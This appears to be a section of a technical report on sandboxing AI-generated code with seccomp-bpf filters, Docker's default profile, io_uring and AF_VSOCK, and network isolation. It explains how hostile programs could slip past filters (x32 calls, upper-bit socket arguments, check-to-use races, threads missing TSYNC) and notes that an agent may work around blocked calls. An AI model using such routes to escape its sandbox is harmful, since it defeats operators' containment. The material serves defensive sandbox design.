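| 2 (IPv4) | Allowed by both | Allowed: below 38 |
| 38 (`AF_ALG`) | Allowed by "not 40" | Refused |
| 39 | Allowed by both | Allowed: equal to 39 |
| 40 (`AF_VSOCK`) | Allowed by "not 38" | Refused |
| 41 | Allowed by both | Allowed: above 40 |

In simplified form, the program that the kernel runs for these rules looks like this:

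```
load the architecture
    not x86-64           -> kill
load the call number
    x32 marker set       -> kill
    not 41 (socket)      -> go to the rules for other calls
load the first argument
    below 38             -> allow
    equal to 39          -> allow
    above 40             -> allow
    anything else        -> refuse with error 1
```

Docker Engine 29.4.2 shipped these three ranges in its default profile. The developers added a check that stops the profile's source code from compiling if the two families' numbers are not 38 and 40. According to Docker's *release notes* (2026), version 29.10.0, released in November 2026, also blocks obsolete socket families, so an operator who copied the three rules from an older profile now has a more permissive filter than Docker's default.

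An operator can also write the refusal directly. Shepherd (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the oss-security mailing list, gives a rule that returns error 97 ("address family not supported") when the first argument of `socket` or `socketpair` equals 38. This rule is easier to read than three ranges, and its error is more informative. An operator who combines it with a general rule that allows `socket` should test the result, because libseccomp merges rules about the same call.

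All these rules share a weakness described in the man-pages. Each argument in the record is 64 bits wide, and the filter compares all 64, but `socket` uses only the lower 32 bits of its first argument. A value with extra bits set in its upper half therefore passes a rule that allows everything above 40, even though the kernel treats it as an ordinary address family. Rules that allow only exact values, such as 1 for local sockets and 2 for IPv4, avoid the problem because a value with extra upper bits matches none of them. They are the better choice for a job that needs only one or two address families.

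### Why the filter must check the architecture

A 64-bit Intel or AMD processor can also run 32-bit programs, which use different system call numbers. In a 64-bit call, number 102 is `getuid`, a harmless request for the program's user ID, but in a 32-bit call it is `socketcall`, an old call that can create and use sockets. A filter that allowed `getuid` by number alone would also allow `socketcall`. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls this the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

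The filter has to check the architecture on every call, even if the operator installs only 64-bit software in the image. Docker (2026) explains in its account of the Copy Fail repair that a 64-bit process can also make 32-bit calls.

The architecture value does not distinguish every calling convention. Linux has a third, rarely used convention called x32, which runs on the same processors and reports the same architecture as ordinary 64-bit calls, and only a marker bit in the call number tells them apart. If a list of forbidden numbers omits the versions with this bit set, a program can bypass the list by setting the bit. Kernels before 5.4 also accepted some irregular combinations of number and marker bit, which a filter for those kernels must refuse.

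libseccomp takes care of most of this by generating a separate set of checks for each architecture in the profile. By default, it kills a thread that makes a call through an architecture that the profile does not list. Docker's default profile lists 32-bit x86 and x32 alongside x86-64, because some containers run old software. The 1,000 Python programs need only x86-64, which is why the profile above lists nothing else.

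### Why the filter cannot follow pointers

A pointer is the memory address where data is stored. When a program opens a file, it passes a pointer to the file name. The BPF language has no instruction for reading the memory at that address, so a filter can check the pointer's value but not the file name.

A seccomp-bpf filter cannot read the file names passed to a system call, and this restriction prevents a race between check and use. If it could read them, one thread of a hostile program could ask to open a permitted file, and another thread could overwrite the name in memory after the filter approved it but before the kernel read it again to open the file. The kernel would then open a file that the filter never checked. This kind of race, called time-of-check to time-of-use, has affected many older tools that intercept system calls.

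A seccomp-bpf filter avoids the race because it checks only the values in the record. The kernel saved these values from the processor's registers when the call began, and another thread cannot change them afterwards. The filter therefore cannot base a decision on data in the program's memory.

| What the operator wants to control | What the filter receives | What can enforce it instead |
|---|---|---|
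| Which files a program opens (`openat`) | The address of the file name | Mounts, file permissions, an LSM |
| Which programs it starts (`execve`) | The address of the file name | The contents of the image, `noexec`, an LSM |
| Which machine it contacts (`connect`) | The address of a block holding the destination | No network, or a firewall outside the container |
| Which socket family it uses through `socketcall` | An operation code and the address of the other arguments | A profile without 32-bit calls, or an LSM |

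Docker ran into the problem in the last row in 2026. `socketcall` passes the address family in memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read, so the new rules for `socket` did not cover it. Version 29.4.2 therefore blocked `socketcall` entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including game servers and anything the Go toolchain had compiled for 32-bit x86. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux. These check the address family when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has copied the arguments into its own memory, so the check works whichever system call the program used. Version 29.8.0 also moved the restriction on `AF_VSOCK` to AppArmor and SELinux.

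Cormack, in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, withdrew an earlier set of Docker's socket rules for the same reason, and advised users who wanted them to block all 32-bit calls in a custom profile. Blocking those calls is still the simplest solution for the test job, and it works on hosts without AppArmor or SELinux, where Docker's default profile leaves `socketcall` available. Docker's table of blocked calls lists `socketcall` as denied, which does not match the change in 29.4.3, so an operator should check the profile instead of relying on the table.

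The filter also can't check all the arguments of some newer calls. `clone3`, which creates processes, takes its options in a block of memory, whereas the older `clone` takes them in a register. Docker's default profile normally makes `clone3` fail with a "not implemented" error, so the C library uses `clone` instead, whose options the filter can check. The `io_uring` interface lets a program queue operations, such as opening a file, in memory that it shares with the kernel. The filter can check the call that starts work on the queue but not the operations in it.

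A few requests never reach the filter. For speed, Linux places some kernel code, mainly for reading the clock, in each program's memory, where the program can run it without a system call. A filter that blocks the clock calls therefore does not stop a program from measuring time. The same program can also behave differently on two machines under such a filter, because on some hardware this code falls back to a real system call, which the filter blocks.

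### What "isn't a sandbox" means

The Linux kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a way to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach. It says filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes. Rules about what a program may do with particular data belong in other mechanisms, such as a Linux Security Module (LSM).

In the test job, program 421 has to open files, read them and write output, so the filter must allow `openat`, `read` and `write`. The filter cannot distinguish opening a stray answer file from opening the input, so the mount and the file permissions must still keep the answers away from the program.

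The documentation also warns that rules about arguments can make a filter look like a more complete sandbox than it is. For example, the socket rules usefully keep programs from reaching the kernel's `AF_ALG` code, but a rule that allows IPv4 sockets doesn't limit where the program sends data.

### Letting another process decide

Sometimes the right answer does depend on data in memory. A container manager may want to permit one particular mount while refusing all others, for instance. For such cases Linux 5.0 introduced user notification, the `USER_NOTIF` verdict, which hands the decision to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The exchange goes like this:

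1. When the container software installs the filter, it asks the kernel for a special file descriptor and passes this to the supervisor.
2. The sandboxed program makes a call for which the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`. The kernel pauses the calling thread.
3. The supervisor reads a message with an identifier, the process number and the same record that the filter received. If it has enough privileges, it can also read the program's memory, including a file name or a destination address.
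4. The supervisor replies. It can refuse the call with an error, carry out the operation itself and return the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

If no supervisor is attached, the call fails with "not implemented", so a crashed supervisor does not open the sandbox.

Letting the system call continue brings back the race, because the kernel reads the file name again from the program's memory, where another thread may have replaced the harmless name that the supervisor read. Continuing is safe when the decision depends only on the values in the record, or when another mechanism would stop a forbidden operation anyway.

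*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for code written by AI agents, avoids the race for network connections. Its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The supervisor never lets the original call continue, so a later change in the program's memory has no effect. Around each read, it also checks with the kernel that the request is still valid, since the calling process may have ended and another may have taken its process ID.

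Starting a program is harder, because a supervisor cannot do it on another process's behalf. Before Sandlock inspects the arguments of `execve`, it freezes every thread and process that could alter the memory that holds them, and it refuses the call if it cannot freeze them all. Wang and Zheng still treat the arguments as a warning sign, not a security boundary, because a hostile program can rename or rewrite a forbidden tool. Sandlock leaves rules about file paths to Landlock, a Linux security module that an unprivileged program can apply to itself.

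The supervisor is additional trusted code that reads hostile input, so a mistake in it can do more harm than the feature is worth. The 1,000 test programs don't need mounts, network access or any other operation that requires a case-by-case decision, so a fixed filter is enough for them.

### What filtering costs

A fixed filter slows a program very little. Wang and Zheng measured the speed of Redis, a database that makes many small system calls, on a six-core workstation. Under Sandlock, which combines a seccomp-bpf filter with Landlock and a supervisor, Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second, against 75,500 without a sandbox, and 74,200 read requests a second, against 73,900. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they are measurement noise. Redis reached only about 76% of its normal speed in a Docker container, but that figure includes the effects of Docker's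 networking and storage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Docker's filter.

Filtering adds little overhead on current systems partly because the kernel often doesn't have to run the filter. Since Linux 5.11, when a process installs a filter, the kernel works out which calls the filter always allows, whatever their arguments. It marks these in a table with one bit per call number, and later checks the table instead of running the filter. In the test job, the kernel skips the filter for `read` and `write`. It runs the filter for every `socket` call if the rules for `socket` depend on the address family, and for every refused call, because the table never stores refusals.

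Kernels before 5.16 by default turned on protections against certain processor flaws for any process with a filter. These protections could slow the process's ordinary calculations as well as its system calls, adding more delay than the filter itself, so a harness on an old kernel may run noticeably slower.

User notification takes far longer, because the kernel has to wake the supervisor and wait for a reply. Wang and Zheng sent short messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs, with the supervisor handling each send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the slowest 1% rose from at least 33 to at least 114. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a call to a web service that takes a tenth of a second, but over 100,000 round trips they add up to 3.5 seconds.

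## Which system calls should the filter allow?

Docker's default profile has to suit databases, web servers and compilers, so it allows most Linux system calls. Docker says the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 calls, but that count looks old, since the table of significant blocked calls on the same page has 55 rows. A program that reads one file and prints JSON could run with far more calls blocked, but blocking them takes work and can break harmless programs.

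### What the default profile blocks

Docker gives a reason for every call in its table. Apart from obsolete calls such as `uselib`, most of them fit into five groups:

| Reason for blocking | Example | What the call does | Does a missing capability also block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces do not cover it | `keyctl` | Uses the kernel's key store, which containers share | No |
| | `clock_settime` | Changes the host's clock | Yes, `SYS_TIME` |
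| It changes the kernel | `init_module` | Loads code into the kernel | Yes, `SYS_MODULE` |
| | `kexec_load` | Loads a replacement kernel | Yes, `SYS_BOOT` |
| It inspects other processes | `process_vm_readv` | Reads another process's memory | Yes, `SYS_PTRACE`, except between processes of the same user |
| | `perf_event_open` | Records detailed activity, which can leak information about the host | Partly, depending on a host setting |
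| It creates or joins namespaces | `unshare` | Moves the process into new namespaces | Yes, `SYS_ADMIN`, except for user namespaces |
| | `setns` | Joins an existing namespace | Yes, `SYS_ADMIN` |
| It has a history of flaws | `io_uring_setup` | Sets up a queue of operations for the kernel | No |
| | `open_by_handle_at` | Opens a file by an internal identifier instead of a path | Yes, `DAC_READ_SEARCH` |

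For 35 of the 55 rows, Docker lists a capability that also guards the call. The filter still helps with these calls because it blocks them before the kernel runs the code that contains the capability check.

The filter matters most for system calls that need no capability. On many Linux systems, any user can call `unshare` to create a user namespace, and the calling process becomes root inside it with a full set of capabilities. These capabilities give it no power over the host's own resources, but they let it run kernel code that an ordinary user normally can't reach, such as the code for mounting file systems or configuring firewalls. Docker's filter prevents this, but `--cap-drop ALL` and `no-new-privileges` don't.

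Some of the profile's rules depend on the container's capabilities, so adding a capability can also loosen the filter. If an operator adds `SYS_ADMIN` because a tool needs to mount something, the default profile also starts to allow `mount`, `setns` and `unshare`. A change in Moby (2022) narrowed this a little by tying `bpf` and `perf_event_open` to two smaller capabilities, `BPF` and `PERFMON`. The profile relies entirely on capabilities to restrict some calls. For example, it allows every variant of `chown`, which changes a file's owner. According to Moby's change history, letting capabilities block these calls was simpler because Docker may need them before the container starts.

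### Why Docker removed io_uring

Programs normally ask the kernel for one operation at a time. Programs that handle thousands of files or connections lose time this way, and `io_uring` is a faster interface for them:

1. The program calls `io_uring_setup`, and the kernel creates two queues in memory that it shares with the program.
2. The program writes requests into the first queue, such as opening a file, reading from it or connecting to an address.
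3. A single call to `io_uring_enter` starts the whole batch. In one mode a kernel thread watches the queue, so the program doesn't even need that call.
4. The kernel writes the results into the second queue.

A filter that refuses `openat` or `connect` does not stop a program from queuing the same operation through io_uring. Corbet (2026), in *Task-level io_uring restrictions*, calls io_uring "for all practical purposes, an independent system-call API". Its maintainer, Axboe (2026), concedes in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* that software such as Docker can do little with seccomp except disable io_uring entirely.

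`io_uring` also had a poor security record. Google (2023) reports that 60% of the submissions to its reward programme for working Linux kernel attacks over the previous year used `io_uring`, and that it paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used it. Researchers look where they expect to succeed, so the 60% doesn't measure the interface's share of all kernel flaws, but real attackers choose targets in much the same way. Google disabled `io_uring` on ChromeOS and used a seccomp-bpf filter to block Android apps from using it.

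Datadog once advised operators to copy Docker's default profile and delete the three `io_uring` calls. Docker has since removed them from the default profile. Some users lost speed as a result. In Moby's *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user of Docker Engine 25.0.4 reports that `io_uring` fails with "operation not permitted", although an older interface for the same purpose still works. The removal does not affect the 1,000 test programs, because Python's standard library does not use `io_uring`.

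Linux 7.0 offers a less drastic option than blocking io_uring. Axboe added filters that examine queued requests and that child processes inherit; Linus Torvalds merged them on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h* (2026). They are useful for a database that needs io_uring's speed. For hostile code that doesn't need io_uring, refusing `io_uring_setup` is simpler and blocks access to all the kernel code behind it.

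### Recording the calls that a program makes

To build a tighter profile for the test job, the research team should write a few dozen reference programs that do what the task requires, record their system calls and allow only those. The team should not record the AI-generated programs being tested, because the filter would then allow any call a malicious program made during recording.

One way to find out which calls a program needs is to start the container with a profile whose default action is `LOG`, so that the kernel logs every call the profile does not name. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* includes a ready-made profile of this kind, `audit.json`. `LOG` blocks nothing, so it is suitable only for programs the team trusts.

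The other common tool is `strace`, which prints a program's calls as it runs. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) found that `strace` produces longer lists than the paper's own recorder because `strace` starts before the program and so includes the calls that load the program into memory. The paper counts those calls as unnecessary because its filter takes effect only after loading. Docker's filter is already active during loading, so a Docker profile has to include them. The profile must also allow a few calls that runc makes after installing the filter, which `strace` misses if it runs inside the container.

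Recording a program's system calls captures only the calls it makes during the recording. *Confine*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, gives the example of the web server Nginx, which uses `unlink` to delete old files from its cache. In the configuration they examined, Nginx makes this call only when the cache is full. A test could run for days without filling the cache, and the resulting profile would block `unlink` and make the server fail months later. Running the test for longer doesn't help unless somebody thinks to test a full cache.

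### Working the calls out from the program's code

Static analysis examines a program without running it and can find calls on paths that no test takes. Confine, the tool that Ghavamnia and colleagues built, combines a little recording with a lot of static analysis:

1. It starts the container and notes every executable that runs in the first 30 seconds.
2. It finds the libraries that those executables load, and lists the C library functions that they use.
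3. It looks up which system calls each function can lead to, using a map made once for each version of the C library.
4. It adds any calls that the programs make without the C library, and the calls that Docker needs to start a container.
5. It writes a seccomp profile that forbids everything else.

In a test on 150 public Docker images, Confine's seccomp profiles blocked at least 145 of the kernel's 326 system calls for about half of the images. The number blocked ranged from 100 to 219, while Docker's default profile at the time blocked 49 fully and four in part. Confine's profiles also blocked access to 51 known kernel flaws beyond the 25 that the default already covered.

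Of the 51 flaws, 26 are reached through a single call, `ioctl`, which sends device-specific commands, and only one of the 150 images could run without it. Seven of the 51 became unreachable in more than 130 images. The typical container was therefore protected from far fewer than 51 flaws.

Of the 150 containers, 146 ran properly under their new profiles. Three of the four failures involved programs written in Go whose source code the tool could not analyse or obtain, and the fourth involved a Java program that called the operating system directly. For most of the 146, running properly meant that the container started, kept running and wrote the same kind of log as before. Ghavamnia and colleagues tested ten popular images more thoroughly with benchmark programs.

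Static analysis tends to allow more calls than a program needs. For Nginx, Confine kept 160 calls, whereas an earlier study that recorded the calls Nginx made found 76. The gap is wider for Python, because Confine analyses the interpreter and its libraries instead of the script. The interpreter can open sockets and start programs, so the profile has to allow both, even if the operator knows that no script should ever do either.

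Confine also writes its profile as a list of forbidden calls, which goes out of date when new kernels add calls, so operators should convert the profile to an allowlist.

Other tools make the trade-off differently. sysfilter extracts the calls from compiled programs without needing source code, but Rossi and colleagues point out that it keeps too many when a program uses shared libraries. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) presents Chestnut, which starts with static analysis and refines the list by running the program. *RSDS* (2020) also combines the two methods and reports allowing 69% to 86% fewer calls than Docker's default configuration, without loss of function in the containers it tested. A more recent tool, *BEACON* (2025), relies on recording but runs each container in a realistic environment to trigger more of its normal behaviour.

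### Separate profiles for start-up and execution

A program often needs its most dangerous system calls only at startup. A server may use `execve` to start helper programs during setup and never again, but a single profile covering the whole run still has to allow the call.

SPEAKER, an early approach described in the cloud security survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), gives a container one list of allowed system calls for booting and another for running. It removed more than half of the calls for containers that store data. *Temporal system call specialization for attack surface reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) made the same division for servers by analysing their source code. SysPart, by Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos, Göktaş and others, analyses compiled programs instead, and on six popular servers it performed about as well as methods that need the source.

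SysComb divides a server's life into four phases: starting, waiting for a connection, serving a request and cleaning up. Rossi and colleagues recorded nine servers, including Nginx, Redis and PostgreSQL. Compared with one filter for the whole run, filters that can only become stricter allowed an average of 12% fewer system calls while the server waited, 21% fewer while it served a request and 76% fewer during clean-up.

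The serving phase matters most for security because that is when the server handles other people's data. Rossi and colleagues compared a single filter with the filter for that phase against 45 recent kernel flaws. The narrower filter gave better protection against 17 of them, though not necessarily in all nine servers, and made no difference for the other 28.

SysComb doesn't work directly with Python, since it recognises the phases by watching for particular places in a compiled program. The test job can get a simpler version of the same benefit with a small launcher, a trusted script in the image that starts before the model's code:

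1. Docker installs the first filter, which allows `execve` and starts Python with the launcher.
2. The launcher imports the libraries that the task permits, such as NumPy.
3. It installs a second filter without `execve` and the other start-up calls.
4. It runs program 421 in the same process.

Program 421 is then subject to both filters. This works only if the first profile allows the `seccomp` call. In step 3, the launcher must also request that the new filter apply to all existing threads (an option called `TSYNC`). By default, a filter covers only the thread that installs it and whatever that thread starts later, and importing NumPy may already have started other threads. Without `TSYNC`, the hostile program may be able to use one of them to escape the second filter.

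### A profile for a Python program that only computes

Kubernetes publishes an allowlist of a few dozen calls that makes a reasonable starting point. It suits a program that accepts network connections, so `socket`, `bind`, `listen`, `connect`, `sendto` and `recvfrom` can go. Python needs some others in order to load itself and its modules. For a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, the result is roughly these 40 calls:

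| Purpose | Calls | What a hostile program can still do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Python | `execve`, `arch_prctl`, `set_tid_address`, `set_robust_list`, `rseq`, `prlimit64`, `getrandom` | Replace itself with another executable from the image |
| Managing memory | `brk`, `mmap`, `munmap`, `mprotect`, `mremap`, `madvise` | Fill its 512 MB, or load machine code and run it |
| Finding and opening files | `openat`, `close`, `newfstatat`, `fstat`, `access`, `readlink`, `getdents64`, `getcwd`, `lseek`, `fcntl`, `ioctl` | Search the image and the input folder for anything that user 10001 can read |
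| Reading and writing | `read`, `pread64`, `write` | Copy what it finds into the result, or print without end |
| Locks and signals | `futex`, `rt_sigaction`, `rt_sigprocmask`, `rt_sigreturn`, `sigaltstack` | Wait until the harness kills it |
| Identity and exit | `getpid`, `gettid`, `getuid`, `geteuid`, `getgid`, `getegid`, `exit`, `exit_group` | Report success after doing something else |

The exact list depends on the versions of Python and the C library, so the team should base the final list on the recording. It also has to add the calls that runc makes just before Python starts. runc is written in Go, and the Go runtime may call `epoll_pwait`, `nanosleep` or `tgkill` at unpredictable moments. A profile without these calls could work in ten trial runs and then fail under heavy load.

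`ioctl` deserves its own rule, given how many of Confine's flaws lay behind it. Python mostly uses it to ask whether a file is a terminal. The number of that request, `TCGETS`, is 21505 and arrives as the second argument, which the filter can check:

```
{
  "names": ["ioctl"],
  "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
  "args": [
    { "index": 1, "value": 21505, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }
  ]
}
```

A rule that checks argument values can allow one `ioctl` request and block the thousands of others. An extended version of *Confine*, tested on 27 container images, generates such rules automatically.

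The list has no call that creates a process or a thread, so `subprocess` and `multiprocessing` fail, as does NumPy if it tries to start a thread for every core. Setting the environment variable `OPENBLAS_NUM_THREADS=1` prevents the NumPy failure in the usual builds. If the task needs threads, the profile can allow them while still blocking new processes by permitting `clone` only with the `CLONE_THREAD` flag and, like Docker's default profile, returning "not implemented" for `clone3`.

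Temporary files are another gap. A program can create one in `/tmp` with `openat`, but Python's `tempfile` module also needs `unlink` to delete it afterwards. Allowing `unlink`, `mkdir`, `rmdir` and `rename` adds little risk, because the program can write only to `/tmp` and the shared memory at `/dev/shm`.

If the filter blocks `socket`, a program cannot create a network connection even if somebody starts the container with a network by mistake. The program also cannot reach kernel code that sockets expose even without a network, as `AF_ALG` did in 2026.

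Even with this short list, program 421 can copy every readable secret into its JSON result. The list doesn't make the kernel safe either. Ghavamnia and colleagues observe that an attacker can use any system call with a kernel flaw behind it, so a flaw behind `mmap` or `futex` would still put the host at risk. They counted two past flaws behind `madvise`, which could be blocked for only one of their 150 images.

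### Is a custom profile worth the trouble?

Docker's documentation recommends against changing the default seccomp profile. That is sensible advice for people who run many different images and want to avoid unexpected failures when the filter blocks a call that one of them needs.

In the test job, a missing call would also distort the result. If a correct program uses a forbidden call, it gets a `PermissionError`, the harness records a failure, and the model looks worse than it is. The team should therefore tell the model which operations are unavailable, and log refusals to distinguish blocked calls from bugs. The team can turn on this logging through the profile's `flags` entry, which Moby has supported since July 2021.

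Profiles also need updating as software changes. Python's `time.sleep` used the system call `select` before version 3.11 and has used `clock_nanosleep` since, so after a routine upgrade, a profile recorded under Python 3.10 could break every program that sleeps. New kernels also add calls, and somebody has to decide whether to allow each one. For Linux 5.12 to 5.16, Moby (2022) allowed some new calls, such as `futex_waitv`, in every container and others, such as `mount_setattr`, only with `SYS_ADMIN`. Docker Engine 25.0 updated the profile to cover calls from Linux 5.17 to 6.7. Operators with custom profiles have to make these updates themselves, and anyone using a copy saved before Docker blocked `io_uring` is still allowing it.

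Those who favour custom profiles reply that the default allows many calls for no benefit. Ghavamnia and colleagues found that at least 100 calls could be removed from each of their 150 images, about twice as many as Docker blocked. Datadog's method of starting from the current default and deleting the calls that the job doesn't need answers part of the maintenance objection. The result is looser than a list built from scratch, but it can't be looser than the default it came from, and an operator can repeat the deletion whenever Docker publishes a new version.

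A custom allowlist is worth a day's work for the test job, which avoids most of the usual difficulties. The job uses one image, pinned by digest, so Python and its libraries change only when the team rebuilds the image, and the team can record the system calls again then. Each program runs for at most a minute and does one kind of work. If the filter wrongly blocks a call, the team has to repeat one test, but no service breaks.

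Docker's current default filter, kept up to date, is the better choice for a coding agent that installs packages, compiles them and runs whatever tests a project contains. A list of the calls such an agent needs would soon be nearly as long as Docker's, and the agent would treat each omission as a problem to work around.

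## What does removing the network cut off, and what changes if one destination is allowed?

The hardened command's `--network none` option keeps a program from reaching other machines by giving the container a network with nothing attached. It does not block a few paths out of the container that don't use the network. Some jobs need an outside service, such as a package index. Allowing even one weakens the boundary more than it appears to, because a hostile program can use any of that service's functions.

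### An empty network

Docker normally attaches each container to a virtual network on the host, and the host forwards the container's traffic to the outside. With the `none` driver, Docker creates the container's network namespace but doesn't connect it to any network. Docker's *None network driver* shows that such a container has only a loopback interface, at 127.0.0.1, which processes in the container can use to exchange data with each other. There is no IPv6 loopback address, so a harmless program that starts a test server on `::1` will fail.

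Suppose program 421 tries to connect to a machine at 203.0.113.7. Under Docker's default filter, the attempt gets this far:

1. The program calls `socket`, and the kernel creates an IPv4 socket in the container's network namespace.
2. The program calls `connect` with the address. The kernel searches the namespace's routing table, a list of which interface leads to which addresses.
3. The only routes lead to loopback addresses, so the kernel returns error 101, "network is unreachable", without sending a packet. Python raises an `OSError`.

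Under the 40-call profile for the test job, the attempt already fails at `socket`.

A name lookup takes a few more steps to fail. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as `example.org` into addresses, and programs normally ask a server called a resolver to do the translation:

1. The C library checks `/etc/hosts`, a file with a few fixed names, and does not find `example.org`.
2. It reads the resolver's address from `/etc/resolv.conf`.
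3. It tries to send the question there. If the resolver is on another machine, the kernel has no route to it. If the address is a loopback address, such as 127.0.0.53, the question goes to the container's own loopback interface, where no resolver is listening.
4. The library gives up, and Python usually reports a "temporary failure in name resolution".

Some harmless programs respond to a "temporary" failure by retrying until the harness stops them. The team should tell the model that the job has no network, or these programs will look slower or worse than they are.

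The missing routes also protect the operator's systems. Cloud providers run a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, that gives a virtual machine information about itself and often temporary access keys. A container on Docker's normal network can sometimes reach this service and obtain the host's keys. Program 421 has no route to the service or to the containers running programs 422 and 423.

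The program can't attach a network by itself. Creating an interface requires the `NET_ADMIN` capability, which the container doesn't have, and connecting that interface to anything outside requires privileges on the host.

### What the network setting does not govern

A Unix socket connects two processes on the same machine, usually through a special file. The kernel finds that file by its path, so access depends on mounts and file permissions, not on the network namespace. If an operator mounts a host folder such as `/var/run`, the container may gain access to a database, a password agent or the Docker daemon. A service at the other end can also pass the program an open internet connection, which will work because a socket stays in the network namespace where a process created it. Some Unix sockets have a name but no file. These do belong to a network namespace, so `--network none` prevents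 the container from reaching the host's.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of a container that has no network but deliberately includes a mounted Unix socket. The socket leads to a proxy on the host, a program that forwards approved requests.

Docker gives an ordinary container only a few device files, such as `/dev/null`. The `--device` option adds others. A serial port or modem can carry data to another machine even if the container has no network, and a graphics card lets the program call a large driver in the host's kernel. The 1,000 test programs need no extra devices.

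Data can also leave through a shared folder on the host if a backup or synchronisation service copies that folder elsewhere. The test container has no writable folder on the host, so code inside it can't send data out this way.

Sockets in a few address families do not use the interfaces and routes in a network namespace. `AF_ALG` gives access to encryption code in the kernel but not to other machines. Docker's developers argued for years about `AF_VSOCK` because it can reach another machine.

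### AF_VSOCK, the link between a virtual machine and its host

`AF_VSOCK` lets a virtual machine exchange data with the machine that hosts it, even if the virtual machine has no network card. Each end has a number called a context ID instead of an internet address. Administrators use the link for management tools, and some sandboxes use it to connect a virtual machine to a proxy.

The link matters for Docker because many Docker hosts are virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. Until 2026, `--network none` did not block it. Garzarella (2026) explains in *AF_VSOCK* that Linux versions before 7.0 put all these sockets in one shared space, whatever network namespace they came from. A container could therefore contact the hypervisor, or a virtual machine running on the same host, if something there was listening.

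Docker's default profile had blocked the family before, in the set of socket rules that Cormack withdrew because of `socketcall`. KubeVirt, a project that runs virtual machines inside Kubernetes, asked for the block to be restored. In *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, Van Stijn (2022) quotes its reason, which was that any container with the default settings could connect to any of the virtual machines, so KubeVirt could not reserve the link for its own privileged management program. containerd, the software beneath Docker that manages containers, had already made the change.

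On 1 December 2022, van Stijn prepared the same change for Docker's 20.10 branch, an older series that many people were still running. In Moby's *Provide mechanism to trivially re-enable AF_VSOCK in the default seccomp profile*, a user complains that the block arrived without warning in a Friday patch release and took down several clients' systems. The user wanted a new capability that would allow AF_VSOCK again. The maintainers refused because Linux capabilities already have a fixed meaning. They removed the block from 20.10 but kept it in version 23.0 and later.

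Neergaard, who wrote the reversal, said the block was good for security and gave the broken systems as his only reason for removing it. He also warned that a container on the 20.10 branch might still communicate directly with the hypervisor. The default profile on that branch therefore lacks a protection that newer versions have.

hammerg (2023), a user who wanted the newer versions to drop the block too, argued that the host already controls the link. A host that doesn't want such connections can leave out the virtual device, and a program on the host can reject callers it doesn't know. The maintainers replied that a cloud provider may have set up the link without the user's knowledge. They compared it to a port on the host's own loopback interface, which a container cannot normally reach either. As an example of the privilege involved, one of them cited Microsoft's Hyper-V, where the equivalent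 sockets let the host run commands as an administrator in its virtual machines.

hammerg's argument is reasonable for an operator who controls the host and trusts the code. It is weak for hostile code, because a service that expects calls only from trusted management tools may not check them carefully. hammerg also objected that the block pushes people towards privileged containers, which are far more dangerous. A custom seccomp profile that allows only this extra family avoids that, although it takes more work.

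Linux 7.0 finally gave `AF_VSOCK` network namespaces, after Bobby Eshleman of Meta had taken the patches through 16 revisions. Every network namespace is now in one of two modes:

- In global mode, sockets share one space with every other global namespace, as they did before.
- In local mode, a socket can communicate only with sockets in the same namespace.

Global mode is the default, so upgrading the kernel does not by itself isolate any containers. An administrator has to write `local` to `/proc/sys/net/vsock/child_ns_mode` on the host before starting them. The setting cannot be changed after the first write, and existing namespaces keep their mode.

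The isolation covers only the link from a host to its virtual machines and a loopback version for testing. The drivers that a virtual machine uses to connect to its own host have no namespace support yet and always work in global mode. On a rented cloud server, a container in a global namespace can therefore still connect to the provider's hypervisor if the filter permits it. In a local namespace this connection fails, even for a harmless program that needs it.

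For the test job, blocking the `socket` call altogether is simpler and works on every kernel version. An operator who relies on Docker's default settings should test that a container cannot create an `AF_VSOCK` socket, because Docker has added and removed that block between versions.

### Doing useful work offline

Most programs that seem to need a network need it only to fetch something before they start, and a trusted process can fetch that for them.

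The team can install the libraries when it builds the image:

```
FROM python@sha256:<digest>
COPY requirements.txt /tmp/requirements.txt
RUN pip install --only-binary :all: --require-hashes \
    -r /tmp/requirements.txt
```

`--require-hashes` makes pip, Python's package installer, reject any package whose contents don't match the hash the team recorded. `--only-binary :all:` restricts pip to prebuilt packages, so it doesn't run a package's setup script during the build. A malicious package can still run code when program 421 imports it, but only inside the sandbox. A program that imports a library missing from the image fails with a `ModuleNotFoundError`, so the prompt should list the available libraries.

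A fixed list is not enough for a coding agent that works on many projects. The harness can instead download the packages in a container that has network access but no private data, then build the project's image with `docker build --network none`, so the build's commands can use the downloaded packages but not the network. If the model wrote the list of package names, that list needs checking too, because the names go to an outside server and a model that has seen private data could include some of that data in the names.

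Wang and Zheng generalise this idea in Sandlock. They worry about any single process that combines private data, content from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Sandlock lets a developer divide a task into stages, each with its own permissions, and join them with pipes, so that the stage that reads a stranger's web page has no network. Its rules do not control what goes through the pipes, so a stage under an attacker's control can still send misleading data to the next one. The developer also has to choose a division that works.

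Inputs are easier to provide without a network. If a task needs exchange rates or a web page, the harness downloads a copy to `/srv/jobs/0421` before the container starts. All the programs then work on the same data, and the team can repeat the test a month later and get comparable results.

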